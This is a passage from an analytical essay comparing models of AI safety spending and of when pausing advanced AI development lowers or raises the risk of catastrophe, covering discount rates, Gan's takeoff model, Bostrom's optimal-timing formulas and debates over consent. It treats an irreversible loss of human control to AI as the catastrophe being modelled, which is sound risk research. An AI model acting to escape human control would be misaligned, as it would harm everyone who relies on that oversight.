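| PhD student, five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 | 200 |

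The last column assumes that people stay in AI and work at peak productivity for their whole careers, and that research is worth the same whenever they do it. (The two figures of 200 follow from the weights for role, ability and relevance.) On these assumptions, all four student programmes beat both grants. Once the Center adjusts for changing productivity, people leaving the field and the lower value of later research, only the stipends beat the grant to a scientist, and Atlas and MLSS fall behind both grants. Most of the students' research is many years away, while the scientist's is finished within a year.

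The Center values research done a year from now 20% less than research done today. Its reason is that new research fields often grow exponentially, so one more person matters far more in a field of three than in a field of 300. The Center thinks interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, might now have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. It considers even a 30% annual discount plausible, but acknowledges the opposing view that the most useful safety work needs more advanced AI models and so can only happen later.

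An undergraduate entering the third year would take roughly eight years to finish a PhD. At the Center's rate, one research year today is worth 1 ÷ 0.8⁸, or about 6, research years at that point. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, one research year today is worth 1 ÷ 1.2⁸, or about 0.23, research years at that point. The value of the same future researcher differs by a factor of about 26 between these two assumptions.

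The student group's rank changes most, from first among the student programmes at very high discount rates to joint last at very low ones, because its members include PhD students who will produce research soon. A high rate lowers Atlas's estimated benefit most, since its participants are the youngest. The Center also modelled events and prizes for professional researchers, which do better against student programmes as the rate rises. At very low rates, the undergraduate stipends rank above everything else it modelled. The Center warns that the ordering of programmes is generally not robust to the choice of discount rate.

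A 20% discount rate also makes the 60-year horizon nearly irrelevant. If a researcher produces the same amount every year, 89% of the discounted total comes from the first ten years, compared with 17% without discounting. The Center gives an early arrival of advanced AI as another reason for a high rate. A funder who uses that rate and also stops counting research at the expected arrival date could therefore penalise late research twice. Counting a catastrophe in both the discount rate and the expected benefits is the same mistake.

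The results are also sensitive to inputs other than the research discount rate. The Center calls its assumptions first-pass guesses, and found that switching between two plausible views about which topics are relevant could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold. QARYs also exclude work by politicians and lobbyists, so a campaign that persuaded governments to slow AI development would score zero, even if it made the world much safer.

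### A model that counts beyond 500 years

Rethink Priorities, a US research organisation, launched a fund in May 2026 that divides donations among eight other funds covering global health, animal welfare, AI safety, nuclear weapons and biosecurity. It distributed more than $700,000 in its first round, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round*.

Rethink Priorities' Donor Compass model divides effects into six periods, the last of which starts 500 years from now. A donor chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each period, weights for different kinds of benefit, and an attitude to risk. Each fund's score is the sum of its weighted effects. *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example in which the last period has a weight of 0.10 and animals have no weight.

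| Fund | Score using average outcomes | Score with the best outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell (mostly global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

Preventing extinction gets credit for around 10³² years of future human life, so the distant future determines the result in the first column. Lowering the weight on the last period from 0.10 to 0.01 would still leave GiveWell behind Sentinel Bio, because Sentinel Bio needs a weight of only about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ to match it. In practice, the donor either leaves out the distant future or lets it outweigh everything else.

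The second column keeps the same time weights but gives progressively less weight to the best 2.5% of each fund's simulated outcomes, and none to the best 0.1%. All three catastrophe funds then have negative scores, and GiveWell comes first. The scores can be negative because the model allows for safety work doing harm. A longer horizon no longer helps these funds, because it multiplies an expected loss. Whether counting the distant future favours AI safety therefore depends on how much weight a donor gives to the most optimistic outcomes.

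Rethink Priorities combines 14 worldviews, each a set of moral and factual assumptions. Five of these, with a combined credence of 30%, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away. The method of combining worldviews also affects where the money goes. Suppose a donor puts 80% credence on the second column and 20% on the first. If each view controls a share of a $10 million donation proportional to its credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. If the donor averages the scores instead, Sentinel Bio gets everything because its score in the first column is so large.

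Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* also separates life-years saved from life-years "enabled", meaning those lived by people born later. A donor can therefore exclude future people without excluding the later years of people alive now. It uses separate factors for effects that fade over time and for effects too uncertain to call good or bad, whereas a single discount rate would combine all of these considerations.

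Some of the model's other inputs are rough estimates. For example, Rethink Priorities reduces the value of work outside AI by 40% to allow for the chance that AI makes it pointless, and bases that figure on informal conversations and staff judgement. Raising the reduction to 90% directs only slightly more money to AI safety, because many of the model's worldviews give little weight to work with a low chance of success anyway. The model also leaves out second-order effects, such as an intervention's side effects on other causes.

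### What each study counts

None of these studies could properly rank a pause against a research grant. In Jones's model, spending can't change when AI arrives. Shulman and Thornley count the deaths their package would prevent, but not any benefits of AI it would delay. QARYs measure only research. Rethink Priorities scores its AI fund only on the life-years gained or lost through changes in the risk of catastrophe, so if a grant from the fund slowed AI down, the score would include any reduction in risk but not the harm from delaying medical advances.

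| Study | How far ahead it counts | Whose welfare counts | Discounting | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley | Catastrophes within 10 years; remaining lives of those saved | Americans, with a separate figure for those alive now | 7% a year, or 3% | People in other countries; smaller catastrophes |
| Jones | One danger after 5 to 20 years; remaining lives of survivors | People alive now; future people in one variant | 1% a year | Any effect of spending on when AI arrives; later AI risks |
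| *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* | 60 years of research | Nobody directly; it counts research, not welfare | 20% a year | Policy work; the effect of research on risk |
| Rethink Priorities | From now to beyond 500 years | Humans and animals, present and future, as the donor chooses | A chosen weight for each of six periods | Second-order effects; benefits lost through delay |

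## When does delaying advanced AI lower the risk of catastrophe, and when does it raise it?

A pause is an attempt to delay dangerous AI. The delay makes a catastrophe less likely if people use the extra time to remove more risk than the delay adds. Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on what people lose by waiting, but they can't weigh those losses until they know whether the delay lowers the risk.

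### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

The cumulative hazard H is the hazard (the chance of catastrophe per unit of time) added up over a period. The probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 0.1 means a probability of about 10%, and an H of 1.386 means 75%.

State hazard comes from being in a dangerous situation, so it accumulates for as long as the situation lasts. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. Step hazard comes from moving into a new situation, such as training a more capable AI model whose behaviour nobody has yet observed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

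Suppose AI developers pass through ten levels of capability and spend a month at each. Every month adds 0.02 of state hazard and every advance adds 0.05 of step hazard. The total hazard is 0.7, which gives a 50% probability of catastrophe. If the developers spend two months at each level, the state hazard doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the step hazard stays at 0.5, and the probability rises to 59%. Slowing down lowers the risk only if what they learn in the extra ten months cuts the new total of 0.9 by more than 22%.

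*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, as a step risk. Delaying it leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers, from asteroids to other new technologies. In the simplest version of this trade-off, developers launch one system once, and the result is either lasting safety or extinction. Let q be the chance that the launch ends in disaster, and suppose safety research lowers q at a rate of r a year. Let b be the yearly hazard from everything else. Waiting improves the odds as long as

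q > b ÷ (b + r)

Suppose the launch risk q starts at 25% and falls at a rate r of 10% a year. If the risk of catastrophe from other causes, b, is 0.1% a year, developers should wait 32 years, until q is about 1%. This raises the chance of a good outcome from 75% to 96%. If b is 1%, they should launch after about ten years, when q is 9% and the chance of a good outcome is 82%. Waiting 100 years would lower that chance to 37%, well below the 75% from launching at once. A government that mainly fears for its own survival may act as if b were high, and so launch earlier than is best for everyone else.

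### What a month of pause is worth

AI companies release a series of models, and each can be dangerous both to create and to keep running. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a leading company that divides its computing power, or compute, between customers, safety research and research to make its models more capable. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. At any moment its hazard is

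(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Every 0.69 added to S halves the hazard of the current model and all later ones.

Suppose the company stops for a month and then carries on exactly as it would have done. Let m be the amount that a month of research adds to S, A the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model. The research removes roughly a fraction m of all the hazard ahead, which saves mA, while the wait costs w. So

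value of a month of pause = mA − w

At the start of takeoff in Gan's scenario, the first month of pause reduces cumulative hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. A month of pause is worth less later in takeoff, and how long its value stays positive depends on what the company does with its compute during the pause.

| Use of compute during the pause | Value of the first month | Month when the value turns negative |
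|---|---|---|
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | 0.117 | 15.9 |
| Capability research's share moves to safety | 0.255 | 16.7 |
| All of it serves customers | 0.057 | 14.8 |

Takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, so a pause lowers the risk during most of it. (Gan assumes that a company that only serves customers still learns at half the usual rate, partly by studying the models its customers use.) By month 15.9, w has risen from 0.002 to about 0.08, while A has fallen by only a third. A pause stops lowering the risk mainly because the existing model has become too dangerous to keep running. If the company could switch that model off or go back to a safer one, it could avoid much of w, and a late pause might still be worthwhile.

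*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers the 18 months and the 75% "for the sake of example," not as measurements. It also supposes that limits on each company's risk could cut the probability to about 40%. Gan treated those limits as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, with compute standing still, and chose m to reproduce the drop from 75% to 40%. The model therefore can't provide independent evidence that a year's pause would lower the risk that much, but it does show how the value of a pause changes over time if that judgment is right.

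The sign of the result is more robust than its size. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, far below 75%. Lowering the overall risk shrinks A and w in the same proportion, so the value still turns negative at month 15.9 if m stays the same. At 5%, the first month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.004. Even a background hazard of 1% a year would cancel only a fifth of that.

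The switching value of m, where mA equals w, depends on the date. At the start of takeoff, a month of research needs to remove only about 0.2% of the hazard ahead for a pause to lower the risk. By month 15, it needs to remove nearly 5%. The scenario assumes 8.3%, so an early pause would still help if research were far less productive than Gan assumes, but a late one might not. This result depends on the first models being fairly safe. Gan places three-quarters of the danger in the second half of the capability range, so pausing early adds little risk.

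### Counting to the same milestone

A delay moves danger to a later date, so counting risk only up to a fixed date can make a useless pause look effective. Suppose safety research achieves nothing and full speed still carries a 75% risk. The company pauses for 12 months at the start and then follows its original path. An analyst who stops counting at month 18, when the company would have finished without the pause, finds a 7% probability of catastrophe. But by then the company is only six months into its original path, and the most dangerous part is still ahead. When it finishes at month 30, the probability is 76%, slightly higher than without the pause. The comparison should therefore count risk in both cases until the company reaches the same level of capability.

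Gan's main scenario stops at the end of takeoff, assuming that AI still under human control by then can help make its successors safe. Gan also tried versions in which the danger from these systems continues after takeoff. Other catastrophes that might follow a safe transition are a separate matter. The table shows by how many percentage points each of five rules lowers the probability of catastrophe. Total risk at full speed is 75% in every version, and no rule delays progress by more than a year.

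| Rule | Danger ends with takeoff | A quarter of the danger comes later | State hazard continues in full at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 60.3 | 64.3 |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 54.8 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12.3 | 11.2 | 11.8 |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 10.5 | 19.8 | 52.3 |
| Only older models may help build new ones | 6.8 | 12.4 | 29.8 |

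A pause that sends all compute to customers ranks above both the hazard ceiling and the rule about older models if danger ends with takeoff, but below both if a quarter of the danger comes later. The ceiling and the older-model rule slow development mostly towards the end of takeoff. Knowledge gained then can reduce little danger if the count stops when takeoff ends, but a lot if the danger continues. Minimum compute shares rank first in both cases, so the longer horizon reverses only part of the ranking.

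A ceiling on monthly hazard can raise the total risk of catastrophe, because a low hazard over many months can add up to more than a high hazard over a few. Gan's ceiling for all companies combined is 0.0492 a month. A hazard at that level for 30 months would mean a 77% probability of catastrophe, though the policies Gan recommends stay well below the ceiling for most of that time. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the scenario, while full speed still carries a 75% risk, enforcing the ceiling delays progress by 52 months and raises the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points.

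### Whether to pause early or late

The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late in takeoff. The danger is greater then, and more capable AI systems could help with safety research, so each month gained should achieve more. Later pauses can also be worth more in Bostrom's 2026 timing model. Gan's formula favours early pauses partly because it treats research productivity as constant and lessons from early models as remaining fully useful.

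To test those assumptions, Gan compared start dates for a 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety. If productivity stays constant and knowledge lasts, starting at once is best and cuts the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, to 15%. Starting at once is still best if productivity triples during takeoff and knowledge lasts. If productivity stays constant but half of the early knowledge is no longer useful by the end, the best start is month 2.1, but that gains only 0.03 points over starting at once. Starting much later is best only when productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost. In that case, the best start is month 9.2, which cuts the probability by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for starting at once.

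So under the assumptions that most favour waiting, it gains about three points. Gan may understate the case for waiting, since capability research becomes ten times as fast over the same period and safety research might speed up more than threefold. But these calculations leave out a practical risk of waiting. The AI Futures Project warns that the government might change its mind, or that developers might pass even more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees it is time to slow down.

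### When faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress would probably lower the total risk of existential catastrophe, or leave it unchanged, under optimal regulation. They begin with a world that has only state hazard, where the hazard depends on the level of technology. The cumulative hazard is then the sum, over all levels, of

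hazard at that level ÷ speed of progress through it

A society that crosses a dangerous range of technology in five years faces half the hazard of one that takes ten. A society that stops for good while the hazard is above zero will eventually suffer a catastrophe. Faster progress can still make the next few years more dangerous, because people reach risky technologies sooner. Faster progress can therefore look harmful over a short horizon even when it lowers the risk over the whole future.

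Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which protection improves on a fixed schedule rather than as technology advances. The hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor, which falls over time as 1 ÷ (1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero. Faster progress raises the risk here because the policy factor doesn't fall any faster to offset it.

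Gan's model resembles this second case, since safety knowledge builds up with months of research. Much of the disagreement about delay is therefore about what protects against catastrophe. Slowing down postpones that protection if it comes mostly from better AI and the wealth that AI creates, but if it comes from months of study, institution-building and negotiation, slowing down gives that work time to catch up.

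The case for speed is stronger if policy is optimal, because richer people will give up more consumption for safety. The paper's December 2025 version concludes that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledged in a 2024 draft that acceleration can raise risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself is dangerous. Their argument is also about technology as a whole, and a year's pause in AI development would not stop work on vaccines or asteroid detection. It would delay only the protection that depends on more capable AI.

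### Rivals who keep going

A pause in one country leaves companies elsewhere free to continue. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if the United States halted, because much of Chinese companies' progress comes from using American algorithms and training on the outputs of American models. Gan therefore caps the delay to any milestone at 12 months, but does not model the rival itself.

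A pause that loses the lead to a rival raises the risk of catastrophe only if the rival is more reckless. Suppose that developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk and a successful pause lowers it to 40%. If the pause instead hands the lead to a rival whose development also carries a 75% risk, the risk is the same as without a pause. If the rival's development carries a 90% risk, pausing is still safer as long as the chance of losing the lead is below 70%. This calculation leaves out all other reasons to fear a rival's victory.

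The AI Futures Project also thinks that slowing down could protect the American lead. American companies can't yet stop foreign governments from stealing their models, so racing ahead might give China the same systems soon afterwards. If the companies improved their security during a slowdown, they might have a larger lead when it mattered most. But an early pause could use up time that the United States would need later, when the danger is greater. The group's estimates of China's progress are also untested judgments, because the United States has never halted AI development.

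An agreement between countries would largely remove this problem, and the AI Futures Project thinks it could gain years or even decades. But a longer pause gives unused computing power more time to build up.

### Stored-up computing power

In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months even during a pause, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. After a year's pause, the company has four times the compute and can resume at twice its original pace. Gan finds that a pause can therefore lower the risk even if safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the company waits, but later avoids 0.201 because the company spends less time at the more dangerous levels. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk instead, and one that starts at month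 15 raises it by 7.7 points.

The AI Futures Project sees the same build-up of unused compute as a danger, comparing it to dry tinder that could lead to a very fast takeoff once an international agreement ends. The two views depend on how step hazard changes with speed. Gan assumes that doubling the speed doubles the monthly step hazard, so the company faces twice the hazard for half as long and the total stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow the monthly step hazard to rise with speed to the power ζ. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the monthly hazard for half as long, so the total doubles.

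In the ten-level example, moving twice as fast would then halve the state hazard to 0.1 but double the step hazard to 1.0, raising the probability of catastrophe from 50% to 67%. Researchers can't estimate ζ from past catastrophes of this kind, because there have been none. For AI, ζ could well exceed 1, since developers who rush from one model to the next have less time to learn from each.

The company doesn't have to spend the compute it accumulates during a pause on faster development, though. After a year's pause, it needs only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to follow its original research path. The rest can go to safety research or customers. The extra compute can therefore add protection if a rule continues to constrain the company after the pause, but if the pause just expires, the company is free to use that compute to develop faster.

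### What customers lose

In one of Gan's policies, the company does only safety research for 12 months, then repeats its original path a year late and puts all its spare compute into more safety research. With the scenario's research productivity, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 2%. At 0.69 times that productivity, the lowest level that keeps the policy under the hazard ceiling, the probability is 8%.

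Customers receive nothing until takeoff ends at month 30, so the policy gives up all the value of AI services over two years but only 13% over five. At full speed, services grow so quickly that they are worth 13.65 times as much over five years as over two. Losing the first 30 months therefore removes only a small share of the five-year total. If takeoff takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, customers wait until month 48 and lose 43% of the five-year value.

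Which of two policies makes customers lose less service value can also depend on the time horizon. Under the first policy, the company learns for 12 months and then returns safety research to its usual 5% of compute. Under the second, it learns for 7.5 months and then gives safety research 40%. Customers lose slightly less service value under the first policy over two years (51% versus 52%), but slightly less under the second over five years (4.1% versus 4.7%). The risk of catastrophe is similar, at 9% under the first policy and 8% under the second.

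Gan counts these services as if customers were certain to survive to use them. At full speed, there is a 25% chance of reaching the end of takeoff without a catastrophe. Assuming a catastrophe would end all services, the 13% loss becomes a gain. At the scenario's research productivity, the spare-compute policy's expected five-year value is more than twice that of full speed.

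## Should deaths and lost benefits during a delay count against it?

Customers lose some AI services during Gan's pauses. If advanced AI would also cure diseases, some people would die because a pause delayed the cures. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year. An analyst should count against a pause only the deaths that earlier AI would have prevented, but leaving out even a fraction of 62 million deaths would be a large omission.

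Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which considers only people who already exist, whereas an impersonal view also counts everyone who might ever exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A patient who waits may get a better surgeon but may also die before the operation.

### Launching now or never

Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately, at a risk x of the bad outcome, gives a longer life on average than never launching if

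(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If AI would raise remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit is 33%.

Bostrom calculated these two limits without a cut-off date or discounting. With the same death rates, the limits are very different if the analyst counts later years differently.

| What the analyst counts | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years after a good launch, all of them | 97% |
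| 1,400 years, but only those in the next century | 62% |
| 1,400 years, but only those in the next 50 years | 42% |
| 1,400 years, but only those in the next 20 years | 21% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 44% |
| 60 years, all of them | 33% |
| 60 years, discounted at 3% | 15% |

Over 20 years, a cure for ageing adds little, because most people would be alive anyway. The 97% comes almost entirely from years centuries away.

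In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which came before the spending model, Jones considers a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. If AI only makes people richer, a cautious planner, for whom extra income quickly loses its value, accepts a total risk of about 2%. If AI also halves mortality, the same planner accepts about 25%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does and can be compared directly with the years extinction would take away. The acceptable risk rises more than tenfold, although AI is no safer, because the planner has widened the accounting boundary to include deaths prevented. Bostrom's calculation gives a similar result, with halving today's death rate justifying a risk of up to 23% at a 3% discount rate.

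### How long to wait

The choice is rarely between now and never, since safety research can lower the risk while people wait. Let p be the risk of launching today and r the yearly rate at which research lowers it. Let m₀ be the ordinary yearly death rate and m₁ the rate after a good launch. A year's wait removes about r × p of risk. But a share m₀ of people die during that year, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of a much longer life. After a small credit for the ordinary year that people live in the meantime, it is best to launch as soon as

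p ≤ (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

This rule is nearly the same as the one for minimising catastrophe, with ordinary deaths in place of the background risk. The catastrophe rule justified a 32-year wait when the launch risk started at 25% and fell by 10% a year. With Bostrom's death rates instead, the best wait is about 2.8 years, by which time the launch risk has fallen to 19%. The wait is shorter because only people alive today count, and those who die before the launch gain nothing from a safer one.

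The table gives the best delay for several launch risks, without discounting.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

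(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader spotted the error, and the paper's own formula gives 31.4.)

The best delay is short when research is fast, because the risk soon falls, and often also when research is slow, because waiting achieves little. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% of its value each year, waiting a year removes only half a percentage point. That is too little to make up for the deaths during that year, so it is best to launch immediately, even with a 50% risk.

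These delays are too short because Bostrom simplifies 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. The current rate is only about 0.8%, or 62 million deaths among roughly 8 billion people, because most people are young and will die decades from now. The lower figure is more accurate for a decision about the next few years. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, using it raises the best delay from eight months to almost 11 years. The true best delay is somewhat shorter than that, since the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages.

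The best launch date also differs between people. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a delay of about four months for someone with 10 years left and almost 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less to lose and can't wait for better odds. Someone who thinks life beyond about 70 adds little value would conclude the opposite, since the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom replies that people undervalue late life because it now comes with illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to remove.

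### Why a higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the delay

Suppose again that the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Bostrom's formulas give these delays for different discount rates and different qualities of life after a good launch.

| Life after a good launch | No discounting | 3% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
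| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |

If life after a good launch is no better than now, the launch only adds years after people would otherwise have died. Discounting reduces the value of those distant years much more than that of the next few decades, which a bad launch would destroy. People with a higher discount rate therefore have more reason to be careful. If life after a good launch is much better, the benefit starts at launch, and waiting postpones it. A higher discount rate reduces the value of postponed benefits more, so the best launch date is earlier.

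The formulas also give the quality of life at which the effect changes direction. A higher discount rate shortens the delay if life after launch is better than life now by a factor of more than

1 + (m₀ − m₁) ÷ r

If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, life needs to become only 1.23 times as good. If research lowers it by 1% a year, life needs to become 3.4 times as good. An analyst who tests a high and a low discount rate without varying the quality of life could get the direction of the effect wrong.

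Bostrom also allows for the first extra decades of life being worth more than the last. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Using an estimate of this effect from health economics increases the delay in the table from 6.7 years to 8.4.

### A short pause late in development

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the system is five years away, and research lowers the launch risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The risk therefore falls by 48% in the first 16 months after the system exists, but by only another 23% of what is left over the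 next five years.

On these numbers, a short pause between building the system and launching it is best. The best pause is nine months if an immediate launch would carry a 20% risk, 16 months at 50%, and five years at 95%. Bostrom's summary, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," also covers the case where developers could build the system sooner. At a 20% risk, it would then be best to have it at once and pause for 16 months, launching more than three years earlier than they otherwise would.

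This advice is the opposite of Gan's, and nobody has measured the burst of progress it depends on. Bostrom's case for using the late pause to test the system is stronger. Suppose developers don't know how dangerous the system is and run tests that it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In the same scenario, using the results to decide whether to launch or wait raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because developers can launch once the results are good.

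Bostrom also fears that a pause could become permanent, for example because each new generation of leaders finds its own reasons to put off the launch. How much this matters depends on the starting risk. In the simpler model, with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay adds less than a year to a life expectancy of about 1,120 years, while a permanent ban would leave people with 40 years. Even a less than one in a thousand chance of a permanent ban would therefore cancel the benefit of pausing. At a starting risk of 50%, the best delay adds about 210 years, and it would take a 24% chance of a permanent ban to cancel that benefit.

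### How much safety a year of delay must gain

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) argues for faster AI because it could benefit people alive today. Barnett would still accept a one-year delay that lowered the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point.

Counting deaths supports both judgments. Cutting extinction risk by ten percentage points would avert 800 million expected deaths, compared with 62 million ordinary deaths during a one-year delay. Cutting it by one point would avert 80 million, compared with about 620 million ordinary deaths during a ten-year delay. Barnett puts the ten-year figure at nearly a billion, which is too high at today's rate. The switching value, at which the two sides balance, is therefore a cut of about 0.8 percentage points for each year of delay. This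 test is demanding because it assumes that AI would have prevented all of those ordinary deaths from the first day.

Counting ordinary deaths doesn't reverse the case for a short early pause in Gan's scenario. Even when the total risk at full speed is only 5%, the first month of pause removes about 0.4 percentage points of risk, while a month of ordinary deaths is equivalent to 0.065 points. The pause would save more lives than the delay would lose even if research were only about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes.

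Barnett thinks that delay does achieve far less. On this view, AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, and delay would hardly change the odds. Barnett points out that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems they found, so halting development would mostly interrupt the learning. That history is relevant to ordinary failures of AI, but it is weak evidence about an irreversible loss of control, since learning from a crash depended on engineers still being able to build the next aeroplane.

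### Doubts about the medical gains

The benefits of speed depend on AI transforming medicine as no earlier technology has. Barnett argues that anyone who fears extinction from AI should expect this, because a system capable of killing everyone would also be capable of transforming medicine. The two abilities probably do go together, but a disaster could take weeks, while a new treatment would take longer because it has to go through trials, manufacturing and delivery. Barnett makes a similar point about medical AI on its own, arguing that more research money in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they needed a whole industry for liquefying helium.

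If the new lifespan is very long, its exact length has little effect on the best launch date. With research that lowers the risk by 10% a year, increasing the lifespan from 1,400 years to a million raises the risk at which it is best to launch only from 18.6% to 19.2%. But if AI raises remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, developers should wait until the risk is about 6%. Starting from 20%, that takes almost 11 years, compared with eight months for the 1,400-year lifespan. All these figures assume that everyone gets the new medicine, and they leave out the possibility of an outcome worse than death.

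Some of the gain might come without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a breakthrough that cuts age-related decline by 90% within five years. Most people alive today could then wait 50 years for a much safer launch. The paper calculates how such breakthroughs would change the best delay, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are. If people would receive the same treatments even with a pause, an analyst can't count those treatments as benefits lost to the pause.

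### Consent

A footnote in Bostrom's paper says that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. This leads to a severe objection. Suppose a government could extend the lives of 3% of people to 1,400 years by killing the other 97%, chosen at random. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so on the first calculation this is an improvement, but almost everyone would call it an atrocity. Yet it is arguably better than a 97% chance that everyone dies, since it leaves 240 million people who could have children and rebuild.

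The objection doesn't depend on the extreme figure. A launch at a risk of 19% is equivalent in years of life to killing about 1.5 billion people for the benefit of the rest. Bostrom has replied that the first model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that nobody should call its limit an acceptable risk. He also thinks there may be reasons to distinguish a deadly lottery from letting technology progress, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The distinction between killing and letting progress continue is weak when developers know the risk and choose the launch date. Inequality is a better reason to prefer the gamble of a launch to the lottery, but it's hard to believe that the lottery is wrong mainly because some people survive it.

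In real surgery, the patient agrees to the operation. Jan Kulveit objected, in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a planner decide when to operate. People also want their children to have happy lives and the world to continue, and years of life don't measure this. Bostrom answered that an analysis can inform a choice whoever makes it, and that love for parents and grandparents favours an earlier launch just as love for children favours a later one.

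Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* goes further and calls Bostrom's silence about consent a sign of a shockingly elitist mindset. Häggström accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Häggström expects that most people would refuse a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of extinction in exchange for a long life. This is a guess about public opinion, but if it is right, maximising life expectancy on people's behalf would impose a risk that most of them would refuse, however large the estimated medical gains.

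Häggström also complains that Bostrom can disown the paper's conclusions by pointing to its narrow moral assumptions. The paper does say that its analysis implies no particular policy, and its abstract and conclusion both state that it takes a person-affecting view. But the surgery analogy is easier to remember than that restriction, and the analogy is much weaker if future generations count.

### People who are not yet born

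In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years by a method that leaves them unable to have children. Human history ends when they die, and Parfit asks whether that would be bad. If only the welfare of existing people matters, everyone simply gains many centuries of life. Thornley (2024) explains in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that such person-affecting views typically imply that, other things being equal, nobody is ever required to create extra people or make their existence more likely.

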